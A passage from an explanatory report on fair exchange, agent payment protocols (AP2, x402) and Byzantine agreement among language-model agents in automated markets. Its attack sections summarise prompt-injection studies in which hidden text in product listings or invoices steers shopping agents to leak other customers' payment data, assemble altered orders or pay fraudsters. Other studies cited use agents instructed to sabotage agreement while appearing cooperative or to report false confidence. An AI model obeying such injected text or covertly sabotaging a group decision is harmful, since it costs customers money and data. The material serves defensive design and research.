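| Release | The escrow holder pays the seller | A keeps both the camera and the money | Payment is automatic, so it needs nobody's consent |

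The deadlines can create new problems. If reservations are free, a rival's agent can keep reserving the whole stock without ever paying, so the market may need to charge for them. An agent that confirms delivery before the parcel arrives could start the inspection period too early.

Inspection is the weakest step. If A reports that the box contained a brick, the seller can reply that A swapped the camera for a brick. Returning the parcel doesn't settle the dispute, because it will contain a brick either way. Escrow stops either party from taking the $400 during the dispute, but someone still has to decide who gets it. The fairness of the exchange therefore depends on that person's judgement and on the evidence, such as the parcel's weight at each depot.

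Escrow also delays payment. At 5% interest, a ten-day delay on $400 costs the seller about 55 cents. But a dealer that always has 1,000 such sales open has $400,000 tied up, which costs $20,000 a year.

Credit cards work in a similar way. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the card issuer first places a hold on the buyer's credit, which gives the merchant a time-limited guarantee, and the merchant collects the money later. A buyer who is dissatisfied after that can ask for a chargeback, which reverses the payment.

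### Swapping two digital assets with hash locks

Suppose A wants to trade 2,000 dollar tokens on one blockchain for B's one ether on another. No single group of record-keepers controls both assets, so nobody can record the two transfers as one change. According to *Enhancing Blockchain Cross Chain Interoperability* (2025), a contributor called TierNolan proposed a solution on the Bitcointalk forum in 2013, but it remained largely theoretical for another four years.

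The solution uses a hash lock. A picks a secret number s and publishes its hash, h. Nobody can work out s from h, but anyone who sees s can check that it matches. The swap takes four transactions:

1. A locks its 2,000 dollar tokens in a contract that pays B if B presents s within 48 hours, and otherwise returns them to A.
2. B checks that contract and locks its ether in another, which uses the same h. It pays A if A presents s within 36 hours, and otherwise returns the ether to B.
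3. A presents s and takes the ether. The secret is now public.
4. B copies s and takes the dollar tokens.

The times run from the start of the swap and allow 12 hours for each step. If A waits until hour 36 to take the ether, B still has 12 hours to use the secret. If both contracts expired at hour 36, A could reveal s in the last minute, and B might not have time to claim the dollars before A took them back and kept the ether too. Reversing the deadlines would be worse. If the dollars returned to A at hour 36 and the ether stayed locked until hour 48, A could wait for its dollars and then use the secret to take the ether. The agent that knows the secret must therefore lock its asset for longer.

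*Failure is (literally) an Option* (2021) describes such a swap as a hardened version of two-phase commit, the standard method in which a coordinator asks every machine whether it is ready and then tells them all to proceed. A hash-locked swap allows for dishonest parties, whereas two-phase commit assumes everyone acts in good faith. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) notes that the swap doesn't need a trusted party to carry it out. This is consistent with the impossibility result, because A and B still trust the record-keepers of both blockchains to run the contracts correctly and on time.

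| Who goes silent | What happens | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| B, after A locks the dollars | A gets them back at hour 48 | A loses the use of $2,000 for two days |
| A, after B locks the ether | B gets the ether back at hour 36 and A gets the dollars back at hour 48 | Both lose the use of their assets |
| B, after A takes the ether | A also gets the dollars back at hour 48 | B loses one ether |

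In the last case, B may be honest but have crashed. *Atomic Commitment Across Blockchains* (2019) defines commitment as a guarantee that once the parties decide on a transaction, all its changes eventually happen. The swap does not give B that guarantee if B's machine or the first blockchain is down for 12 hours. B can reduce the risk by having a second machine watch for the secret.

### The free option

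Once B has locked the ether, A can wait until hour 36 before deciding whether to complete the swap. If ether rises to $2,200, A completes the swap and gains $200. If it falls to $1,800, A does nothing and gets its $2,000 back. In financial terms, B has given A a free option, worth $100 on average if the two prices are equally likely. B pays for it, because B sells the ether when the price has risen and is left with it when the price has fallen.

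B has a shorter option of its own. After A locks the dollars, B can watch the price until about hour 24 before locking the ether. If the price rises, B can walk away, and A's dollars stay locked until hour 48.

A could pay for its option by putting up a deposit that goes to B if A lets the swap lapse. With ether at $1,800, completing the swap costs A $200, so a $250 deposit gives A a reason to complete it. If ether falls to $1,700, completing costs $300 and A is better off losing the deposit. Shorter deadlines make large price moves less likely but leave honest agents less time to recover from a crash.

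### Deals among several parties

The same method works in a ring. In an example from *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps with Improved Space and Local Time Complexity* (2019), Alice gives a music copyright to Bob, Bob gives altcoins to Carol, and Carol gives bitcoins to Alice. Alice picks the secret and is the first to lock her asset in a contract. If each step takes up to 12 hours, her contract expires after 72 hours, Bob's after 60 and Carol's after 48. Alice uses the secret to take Carol's bitcoins, Carol uses it to take Bob's altcoins, and Bob uses it to take the copyright. Each of them has at least 12 hours to act after the secret appears.

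Herlihy (2018), in *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps*, showed which exchanges can use this method. A path of transfers must lead from every party to every other. If it didn't, some group would receive assets from the rest and give nothing back, so it would have no reason to take part honestly. Every closed loop of transfers must also include at least one party that creates a secret. Otherwise, each party in the loop would wait for the previous one to lock first.

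When these conditions hold, Herlihy's protocol guarantees that all transfers take place if everyone follows it, that nobody who follows it ends up worse off because others deviate, and that no coalition has an incentive to deviate. The last two guarantees don't cover price changes during the swap. When ether falls to $1,800, A has an incentive to stop, and if A does, B is worse off than if A had completed the swap.

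Some ordinary trades don't fit into a swap. Suppose a broker buys a digital concert ticket for $400 and resells it for $420, but has no money of its own. In a swap, each party locks something it already owns, and the broker owns neither the ticket nor the cash. *Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce* (Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira, 2019) proposes a more flexible arrangement called a deal. The owner locks the ticket in escrow, and the buyer locks $420. The parties then make provisional transfers within the escrow. The ticket goes to the broker and then to the buyer, while $400 goes to the owner and $20 stays with the broker. Each party checks what it will receive and votes on whether to complete the deal. If the deal fails, the ticket and the $420 go back to their original owners.

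Herlihy and colleagues offer two ways to run the vote. One needs no central party but, like the swap, assumes that messages arrive within a known time. The other tolerates the longer delays of partial synchrony, but all the parties must use one shared record to establish whether the deal went ahead, so they have to agree on which record-keepers to trust.

### What agents' payment protocols prove

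Most language-model agents pay through newer protocols that deal mainly with authorisation. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, is built around two signed authorisations, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what it may spend. If the customer is absent, a purchase works like this:

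1. The customer signs "open" mandates that set limits, such as a particular pair of shoes for less than $100, and name the agent's public key.
2. The agent assembles an order, and the shop signs it.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that order. Both include the hash of the shop's signed order, so nobody can attach the payment to a different one.
4. The shop and the payment companies check the signatures and the customer's limits, complete the payment and issue signed receipts.

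If the customer is present, they approve the exact order on a screen that no language model controls. The specification assumes that the shopping agent may be an attacker, yet it relies partly on the agent not to use one open mandate for two orders. Each shop sees only its own order, so the company that supplies the payment credentials is probably better able to notice a double purchase.

The crypto company Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025 for small payments, such as a cent for a weather report. A server answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the payment for the server and later records it on a blockchain. Wang and colleagues cite a count of more than 150 million transactions worth over $40 million in total, or about 27 cents each. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and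 colleagues, 2026) reports that activity peaked in late 2025 and had fallen by May 2026.

The card networks' agent registration schemes and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent complete the comparison.

| Protocol | What someone signs | What it proves about the principal's wishes | What it leaves unproved about the goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, customer present | The customer approves the exact order and payment | The customer approved this order | Whether they match the description and arrive |
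| AP2, customer absent | The customer signs limits, and the agent signs the order | The order is within those limits | The same, and whether a better choice was available |
| x402 | The payer's wallet signs the payee, amount, expiry time and a one-time number | The holder of the wallet's key approved this payment | Which item the payment was for, and whether it arrived or works |
| Trusted Agent Protocol, Agent Pay | The agent signs its request to the shop | A registered agent made the request, which may not reflect the principal's wishes | Everything |
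| Verifiable Intent | A tamper-resistant record covers the customer's instructions and the agent's dealings | What the customer authorised, for use in a later dispute | Whether they match the description and arrive |

None of these protocols makes an exchange fair by itself. Fairness requires escrow or chargebacks, and x402 payments have neither by default. Nobody can reverse an x402 payment once it has settled on the blockchain.

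### Published attacks on AP2

Debi and Zhu (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, attacked a shopping agent built on AP2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Hidden instructions in product listings changed the agent's product ranking every time, and direct instructions exposed another customer's data in 20% of cases. According to a larger study by Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, these rates are imprecise because Debi and Zhu ran only ten trials of a single task, buying basketball shoes.

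Louck and colleagues put hostile text in product descriptions and tested it on the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default. Instructions to fetch another customer's payment details succeeded 90% of the time. Text meant to make the agent assemble a different order from the one the customer had seen succeeded 56% of the time. The third attack used only a factual claim about a product's stock or lineage, with no instruction, and in 73.3% of trials the agent bought a more expensive product than it would otherwise have chosen. The order matched the shop's listing, and all the signatures were valid.

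The third attack also worked on all 17 Google models in the study and on Google's consumer assistant, but it worked only 1.2% of the time on a model from another company. Training can therefore probably reduce the problem, though a shop or bank can't easily check which model a customer's agent runs on. Louck and colleagues built a defence that blocks the first two attacks without rejecting legitimate orders. It compares each order with the listing and prevents the agent from naming another customer's account. It can't block the third attack, because nothing in the order is inconsistent, so it asks the customer to confirm any spending they did not clearly authorise.

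AP2's designers expected agents to be deceived, so AP2 relies on the customer's limits to contain the damage. If a customer allows up to $100 for shoes and the agent buys a $95 pair instead of an equally good $60 pair, the limit caps the loss but doesn't prevent it. Louck and colleagues also found that AP2's sample agent for customers who are present sets no limits at all, so the customer's check of the order is the only protection.

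In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined version 0.2 more broadly and listed 48 threats, rating eight of them high. They demonstrated all eight on their own test system because no complete public deployment was available. One risk is that a customer may approve an order from a marketplace while a seller they never see supplies both the item and the facts for any dispute. The ratings assume that a deployment has no defences of its own, so they help prioritise threats but don't predict how often attacks will succeed.

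### Published attacks on x402

Attacks on the x402 payment protocol often exploit the gap between checking a payment and settling it. If the server delivers as soon as the check succeeds, the payment may still fail. If it waits for settlement, the agent may pay and receive nothing. Li, Wang and Wang (2026) produced both outcomes in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*. On one live service, they used a single payment 248 times because the server did not record that the payment had already been accepted. They also showed that, before any payment, one server with a carefully written description could attract up to 71.8% of agents' choices.

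Ling and colleagues found that because an x402 signature doesn't cover the item, a customer could pay for one item and use the same signature to get another at the same price. Official software packages in several programming languages didn't prevent this. The researchers also found that if a seller of language-model answers bases the price only on the visible answer, a customer can ask a question that makes the model do a lot of hidden work before giving a short reply. They proved that no such price can both be fair to honest customers and limit this abuse.

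Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators that together handle 99% of x402 transactions and found 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Every facilitator broke at least one of the study's eight security rules. Some vulnerabilities allowed free purchases, and others allowed theft of the facilitator's own money. The operators acknowledged the findings, and several, including Coinbase, made changes. Wang and colleagues also examined 119 million past transactions but could not tell which failures were attacks, so the amount stolen is unknown.

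Several of these faults have simple remedies. A server can record each payment's number before it delivers the item, and sign a receipt that names it. Keeping each purchase to a few cents also limits how much an agent can lose if a seller takes the money and sends nothing.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose A's agent sends $400 to a criminal impersonating a camera shop. AP2's records could show what A authorised and what the agent did, but the specification leaves others to resolve disputes. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* states that the aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish liability rules.

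In the United States, the outcome depends on how the agent paid. A legal alert on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, sets out the rules. For UK payments, the table follows *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary*, a commentary published on 2 December 2026 by RUSI, a security think tank.

| Payment | Rule | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer's bank account | Regulation E | Usually the customer, if they gave the agent their credentials, even if it exceeded its instructions |
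| US consumer's credit card | Regulation Z | The customer, if the agent had actual or apparent authority; in practice the shop, if the goods did not arrive as agreed |
| US business payment order, or any wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | Usually the customer, if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |
| UK payment without the payer's consent | Payment Services Regulations 2017 | The bank, but it is unclear when an agent's mistake falls outside the customer's consent |
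| UK payment that a fraudster tricked the payer into making | Mandatory reimbursement since October 2024 | The payment firms, but it is unclear whether tricking the payer's software counts |

RUSI illustrates the British uncertainty with the example of a small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays it. The bank can argue that the owner authorised the payment by giving the agent that task. The reimbursement rules cover small businesses, but they define the fraud as manipulating, deceiving or persuading "a consumer", and this fraudster deceived a program. The owner could therefore fail to recover the money under either set of rules.

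Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about how much needs to change. The alert on Mondaq calls the division of losses between customers and banks "sufficiently clear" and advises companies to manage the rest through precise instructions, approval steps and good records. RUSI argues that regulation has not caught up with fraud aimed at agents. They disagree partly because the two countries' laws differ. But the American rule is clear mainly because it so often leaves the loss with the customer, who may have had no way to notice the fraud.

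Extending reimbursement to agents' payments would give banks a stronger reason to stop suspicious transfers, but a bank can't see the agent's instructions or hidden text in an invoice. The agent's provider can do more about both, so there is a good case for making it bear losses caused by faults in its product. This liability could discourage small providers, and customers might set looser limits if someone else always paid. US law hasn't settled how to divide losses between the customer and the provider, so courts have to decide case by case what the customer said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

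Those records may not settle the matter. In another Mondaq article's example, a consumer asks an agent for the best deal on running shoes and gets a pair they would never have chosen. The purchase was within budget, but nobody recorded what "best" meant. Precise limits would have helped more in the invoice case. If a fixed program had allowed the agent to pay only existing suppliers, using bank details a person had checked, it would have blocked the transfer. If the money had gone out anyway, the owner would have had a stronger argument that they never consented to it.

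## Getting language-model agents to a common decision

Some questions in automated markets require judgement, such as whether a returned box ever held a camera or what a customer meant by the "best" running shoes. A market could put such questions to a panel of language-model agents, so that no single mistaken or dishonest agent settles them. Buyers' agents that pool their orders also have to agree, because they must offer the seller one price. PBFT and its successors solve only part of this problem. They make record-keepers agree on one exact message, but language-model agents rarely word an answer the same way twice, and they may change their answers after reading each other's.

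### Agreeing on a number from 0 to 50

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, began with a very simple task. Groups of agents had to settle on one whole number between 0 and 50, and no agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. Each started with a random number, and every round had three steps:

1. Each agent reads a summary of the previous round, with every agent's number and a shortened explanation.
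2. It sends all the others a new number and a new explanation.
3. It reads the new numbers and votes to stop or continue.

The game ended when two thirds of all the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement was valid only if every honest agent then held the same number and at least one of them had started with that number.

Without adversaries, a fixed program can solve this game in one round, because every agent receives the same list of numbers and can take the smallest. The language-model agents reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of runs, and they failed mostly by running out of time. They ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two open models with about 8 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

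| Groups without adversaries | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Groups of 4 agents | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 agents | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, instructions say all agents are honest | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, instructions say adversaries may be present | 59.1% |

Berdoz and colleagues report 600 runs, but 25 runs for each of the 12 combinations of model, group size and instructions would make 300. Either number is enough to support the overall result, though each comparison between rows uses fewer runs.

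The choice of model mattered more than the size of the group, and the wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Qwen3-14B agents agreed less often and took about twice as long when the instructions mentioned possible adversaries, although none were present. The other version left out this warning and also assured the agents that everyone was honest and cooperative, so some of the difference may come from the assurance. An open market can't truthfully give its agents that assurance, so the 59.1% agreement rate with the warning is probably more relevant.

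### Adversaries that cause a stalemate

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones, all running on Qwen3-14B. The Byzantine agents had instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Even one made the success rate collapse. Most failures were stalemates, and the Byzantine agents rarely got a group to stop without valid agreement, so they damaged liveness far more than safety. A stalemate over a price is less harmful than a double sale, but it is enough for an attacker who wants to stop a rival from trading.

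Some features of the game made stalemates likely whatever model the agents used. With eight honest agents and three Byzantine ones, a two-thirds vote to stop takes eight votes, so if the Byzantine agents never vote to stop, one hesitant honest agent can keep the game going. The instructions also gave honest agents two different conditions for winning: in one, all agents had to propose the same number, and in the other, only the honest agents had to. An agent that followed the first would refuse to stop as long as a single adversary proposed something else. Clearer rules might have produced more agreement.

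In other ways the test was easier than a real market. Byzantine agents had to send everyone the same message, so they could not equivocate. They also could not forge identities or block messages, and Berdoz and colleagues tried only one adversarial strategy. The Byzantine agents still prevented agreement without equivocation, the only method the traitor among the nine generals used to do damage.

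No protocol could have guaranteed this form of validity if the honest agents all started with different numbers, because an adversary that behaves as if it had started with 37 looks exactly like an honest agent that did. This limit probably explains few of the failures, since groups seldom settled on an invalid number. But because of it, market designers should require something achievable, such as a price within the range that honest agents proposed.

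### Throwing out the highest and lowest numbers

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model. The game lasted a fixed number of rounds, and the honest agents succeeded if they all held the same number at the end, no matter who first proposed it. By the 3f + 1 bound, some protocol can bring 15 honest agents to agreement despite up to seven adversaries.

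With only two adversaries, the honest agents often failed to agree. The result depended on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into its answers. The agents agreed in eight of ten trials at a temperature of 0.3, one of ten at 0.5 and none of ten at 0.7. With six adversaries, they failed in all ten trials whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

Anand and Pappas then added a filter. Before an agent saw the others' proposals, a fixed program removed the f highest and the f lowest. The model still chose the agent's next number after reading the remaining proposals. Agreement rose to nearly 100%.

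For example, seven purchasing agents might use such a filter to agree on a fair price for a component when up to two of them may be faulty (f = 2). The five honest agents report $18, $20, $21, $22 and $23, which average $20.80.

| Two false reports | Mean of all seven | Reports left after filtering | Filtered mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 and $50 | $29.10 | $21, $22, $23 | $22 |
| $23 and $23 | $21.40 | $21, $22, $23 | $22 |
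| $0 and $0 | $14.90 | $18, $20, $21 | $19.70 |

When the two dishonest agents report $50, the filter reduces the error from more than $8 to $1.20. When they report $23, the filter makes the result slightly worse than the plain mean, because it removes the honest reports of $18 and $20. The dishonest agents can still move the price by $1.20 with reports that don't look suspicious, which is worth $12,000 to the seller on an order of 10,000 components.

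The filter limits the damage by keeping every surviving number, and therefore their mean, within the range of the honest reports. A false number above every honest one could survive only if f other numbers ranked above it. Those would also be false, making f + 1 false numbers when there are at most f. The same argument applies at the lower end.

If the faulty agents equivocate, filtering once is not enough. Suppose they report $50 to some honest agents and $0 to others. The first group calculates $22 and the second about $19.70. The honest agents' prices, which started up to $5 apart, are now $2.33 apart. If the honest agents report these new prices and filter again, the gap falls to at most $1.56, and further rounds bring it as close to zero as they like. Computer scientists have used this kind of approximate agreement since the 1980s, and it needs the usual 3f + 1 participants. It also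 requires every honest agent to calculate the mean as specified, whereas Anand and Pappas let a language model pick the next number.

The adversaries only pushed toward the ends of the range and had no information about the filter, so the figure of nearly 100% was measured only against crude attackers. The main results come from 30 trials per setting and the follow-up tests from ten, all on one small model.

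The filter also helped when there were no adversaries. In one such test it was set to assume six, and agreement rose from six trials in ten to all ten. Removing six numbers from each end of a list of 15 leaves the middle three, so each agent saw only a few numbers that were already close together. Part of the benefit probably comes from giving the model an easier choice. A market's operator will rarely know the exact number of faulty agents, so it is convenient that the filter can still help when the assumed number is too high. But a filter that removes so many numbers also removes those from honest agents that know something the others don't. If one purchasing agent has read that the component is about to be recalled and reports $5, the filter discards that report even though it is the most useful in the group.

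Filtering added little on a network where agents could talk only to some of the others, because the agents already agreed most of the time without it.

### Trusting the most confident answer

Text answers have no highest and lowest values to remove, so methods for combining them need another way to decide which answers count. CP-WBFT, the method in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses confidence. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If an agent sees a neighbour's answer with a higher score, it adopts that answer. The group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence and breaks ties by the number of supporters.

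The score can come from asking the agent how sure it is, or from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it answers and is trained on examples of right and wrong answers. With the classifier, seven agents that could all communicate directly went from 14% correct answers to 100% in both school mathematics and a safety test, even though six of the seven were supposedly Byzantine. Asking for confidence worked less well, raising accuracy from 70% to 90% in mathematics and from 26% to 30% in the safety test.

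These "Byzantine" agents were weaker models with ordinary instructions, such as GPT-3.5-turbo in a group with GPT-4o-mini, and they did not lie. Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, chosen because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a good confidence score can identify the one capable model in a group, but it does not test what happens when an agent reports a false score.

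In a simple example, seven agents judge whether a camera matches its listing. Six honest agents answer "no, the shutter is broken" with a confidence of 0.9, and a dishonest one answers "yes" with a confidence of 1.0. The six honest agents then adopt the more confident answer, so the panel finds unanimously for the seller.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this attack in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. Each group had four agents on a stronger model, two on a weaker one, and one adversary that gave poor answers and always reported a confidence of 1.0. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, average accuracy under CP-WBFT fell from 62% to zero when all the agents could communicate directly. On 30 commonsense questions, with GPT-5 as the stronger model, it fell from 69% to 14%.

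The classifier would be harder to fool than a self-reported score, but it needs access to each model's internals. A market can't expect competing firms to provide that access, and it couldn't easily check that a firm had connected the classifier to the model that was really answering.

### Having separate agents score the answers

Confidence can instead come from a source other than the agent that wrote the answer. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier design in which each model has a voting weight based on the quality of its responses and its record of trustworthiness. A leader proposes an answer, and the others cast their weighted votes.

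Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, objects that a leader's answer can win without being the best available. Suppose seven agents have answers of different quality, the leader's is fourth best, and each agent supports any answer at least as good as its own. The leader and the three agents with worse answers form a majority, so the group accepts the fourth-best answer. A series of dishonest leaders can also force the group to start again many times, and each attempt is slow because it requires new language-model calls.

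Jo's system, DecentLLMs, has no leader:

1. Worker agents answer the question separately.
2. Evaluator agents score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, including factual errors, logic and relevance to the question.
3. The evaluators send each other their scores in a way that prevents equivocation.
4. Each evaluator combines the scores for an answer by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With one criterion, this would be the ordinary median.
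5. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right. Jo compares this with 64 for a vote that needs two thirds and 50 for a simple majority. Those two figures come from a simulation that assumed the leader always had a particular middling answer, just good enough to pass. A real leader would sometimes have had a better one, so the comparison probably exaggerates DecentLLMs' advantage. Decisions took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were Byzantine, which would be acceptable for a dispute over a camera but far too slow for setting prices on an exchange.

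The geometric median protects against a limited number of evaluators that give dishonest scores. With eight honest evaluators, the system kept choosing an honest answer with up to six dishonest evaluators, but failed with seven. Honest evaluators were still the majority when it failed, so a designer should plan for a larger margin. The system also assumes that every message arrives within a known time.

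Its weakest assumption is that honest evaluators can recognise a good answer. In the example that Jo reports in detail, one wrong answer scored 83.0 out of 100 and one right answer scored only 55.6. The Byzantine answer scored 28.5, but Jo had made it by inserting advertisements and changing numbers, which the evaluators could easily spot. A dishonest seller would write a more plausible answer. If the evaluators run on similar models, they may all overrate the same answer, and taking the median score would not correct an error that most of them share.

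### Letting each agent judge for itself

Lee and colleagues propose Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each agent answers the question, then uses its own model to score how likely its answer and each neighbour's answer are to be right. It discards neighbours' answers that score below its own, lowest first and at most F of them, where F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours it expects. It then reads the remaining answers with their scores and either revises its own answer or keeps it. In the experiments, agents repeated this for six rounds.

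The agents don't all need direct links, but for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. This robustness ensures that discarding messages can't split the network into parts that stop influencing each other.

This method lost little accuracy where CP-WBFT collapsed. On AIME 2025, with direct links between all agents, average accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%, and a majority of the honest agents ended with the right answer on 77% of the problems. On a test of 500 mathematics problems with small open models, communication raised the weaker agents' accuracy from 42% to 55% and the stronger agents' from 68% to 72%.

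The comparison favors the new method, however, because the adversary attacked by reporting false confidence scores, which only CP-WBFT uses. Self-Anchored Consensus ignores them, so a false score of 1.0 has no effect on it. Apart from these scores, the adversary only gave a weak model's answers. The experiment did not test wrong answers written to convince the other agents, which is the obvious attack on a method that relies on their judgement. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that even without an attacker, an overconfident agent may score correct answers below its own wrong one, discard them and never improve.

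The method also doesn't guarantee a common decision, despite its name. On one set of 100 problems, the stronger agents finished with 80% right and the weaker ones with 26%, so they must have held different answers to about half of the problems. Someone still has to count votes at the end. Seven agents also make 91 model calls per question over six rounds, compared with seven if each answers once.

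### Certifying that agents mean the same thing

A yes-or-no vote does not record why each agent voted as it did. Two agents may both reject a camera, one because the shutter is broken and the other because it misread the model number. If the record has to justify a refund, it needs to include their reasons.

*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) describes a protocol that tries to certify agreement on both a verdict and the reasons for it. Each agent submits a verdict, its reasons and the evidence it relied on. The protocol takes the most common verdict, which needs at least 2f + 1 supporters. An encoder then converts each supporter's submission into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. If at least 2f + 1 of these vectors lie within about 37 degrees of one of them, the protocol combines them, and 2f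 + 1 agents sign a hash of the result. If the reasons differ too much, the agents can sign the verdict alone. If the verdict has too few supporters, they sign nothing.

Xu and Ounis tested this on claims about the climate, with ten agents and f = 2. They also proved that checking the reasons cannot produce more decisions than a signed vote with the same guarantee. To guarantee that most honest agents hold the verdict, the group with similar reasons must include more than (n + f)/2 agents, which means at least seven of the ten. Any other verdict then has at most three supporters. The lead is therefore at least four, which is too large for the two dishonest agents to have created, so a signed vote that requires a lead of more than f would also accept the verdict. In the tests, both methods decided the same claims. They decided 72% when the dishonest agents wrote without seeing the honest answers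 and 64% when the dishonest agents read those answers first.

Without the stricter condition, the protocol could certify a verdict that only a minority of honest agents supported. On one claim, five honest agents found the evidence insufficient and three found that it supported the claim. Two Byzantine agents joined the three. The protocol broke the tie in favour of "supported", found the five submissions similar enough, and certified that verdict. Xu and Ounis fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote, but a minority verdict can still win. If the honest agents split four, three and one, two Byzantine agents can join the three and win by five votes to four. Preventing this requires a lead of three, which is why the protocol with the full guarantee leaves more claims undecided.

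The certificate is weaker evidence about the agents' reasons than it appears to be. In an earlier version of the paper, the attackers aimed for a different verdict from the one most honest agents held, so most attackers fell outside the group whose reasons the protocol compares. Those tests therefore provided little evidence about how well the comparison works. The revised version withdraws the claims that depended on them and adds attackers that support the majority's verdict but corrupt the reasoning. Between 70% and 100% of these attacks got into the certified group, depending on the type of attack, and all ten decisions in each test contained some corrupted reasoning.

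No limit, whether 37 degrees or another value, can reliably separate honest agents from attacks, because honest agents word their reasons so differently. A tenth of the honest agents were more than 57 degrees from the centre of their group, while the typical attack was between 33 and 49 degrees away. Any limit loose enough to keep nearly all the honest agents also lets in most attacks.

A much simpler check, which counted how many words a submission shared with those that most other agents used, worked better. When limited to wrongly rejecting at most 5% of honest submissions, it caught between 38% and 80% of attacks, compared with 8% or less for the encoder. It also gives the same result on every machine. The encoder's results can differ in the seventh decimal place, and even that can change a hash completely. An attacker that knows about the word check could copy the honest agents' vocabulary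 more carefully, and Xu and Ounis did not test an attacker that optimised against the check.

Changing the form of the answers may help more than improving the check. In a pilot study, a stricter output format reduced the differences between honest agents about twentyfold without reducing the differences that attacks caused. A delivery panel could therefore ask for a defect from a fixed list and the number of the photograph that shows it, instead of a paragraph of explanation.

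| Method | Model calls per question with seven agents | Do the honest agents end with one answer? | What an attacker would try |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-WBFT, from Zheng and colleagues | 7 | Yes, if they all see the same answers and scores | Report complete confidence |
| DecentLLMs, from Jo | 14, with seven workers and seven evaluators | Yes, if messages arrive on time | Write a wrong answer that the evaluators will like |
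| Self-Anchored Consensus, from Lee and colleagues | 91 | Not necessarily | Write a wrong answer that the other agents will believe |
| Certified meaning, from Xu and Ounis | 7, plus the encoder | Yes, or they record no decision | Support the right verdict with false reasons |

### Whether stronger models would agree more often

The number games used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far weaker than those behind current shopping agents. Success rose steeply from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B, so agents running a leading model might agree almost every time when no adversary is present. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have published a repeat of the games with such a model.

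Lee and colleagues ran the closest test, using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, on problems from HMMT, another mathematics competition. Four honest agents ran on that model alongside three adversaries. All four honest agents solved every problem before communicating, but their accuracy fell to 10% under CP-WBFT. Using a better model didn't protect them in this test, because CP-WBFT makes an agent adopt a more confident answer even if its own is right.

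Under Self-Anchored Consensus, the honest agents finished with 93% accuracy, which is much better than 10% but worse than before they talked. A simple vote on the first answers would have been right every time, by four to three. Strong agents can lose accuracy by discussing a question, so market operators should compare any discussion method with a simple vote before paying for the extra calls.

### Does the classical theory still apply?

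Zheng and colleagues argue that language-model agents are more sceptical of wrong messages than traditional programs, and that they often tolerate more faulty agents than the classical limit of one third. By contrast, Berdoz and colleagues found that their agents failed to agree even when none were faulty. Anand and Pappas see no contradiction with the theory, because a model that simply tries to be helpful isn't running a protocol built to reach agreement.

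Anand and Pappas have the better argument. The proof that three record-keepers can't survive one fault holds for any program, including one that contains a language model. Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy on questions that a capable agent can answer correctly on its own. One agent can solve a mathematics problem that six others get wrong, and a method that identifies that agent will succeed however many others are wrong. But an agent can't work out by reasoning alone which of two buyers accepted an offer first. The messages are the only evidence, so the limit of one third applies in full.

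The theory's guarantees are harder to transfer than its limits, because they cover only participants that follow the protocol exactly. A language-model agent may have an honest principal and good intentions, yet misread a rule or vote to continue when it should stop, which makes it faulty under the theory. Agents that share a model may also all misread the same rule. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing robustness of LLM-driven multi-agent systems through randomized smoothing*, accept that such agents are unpredictable and aim for a weaker guarantee. They use repeated sampling to estimate how likely a group's decision is to withstand interference, and report that this worked in simulations. An estimated probability may be enough for a panel that settles small refunds, but ownership records need the stronger guarantee.

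### Negotiating, or proposing to a fixed protocol

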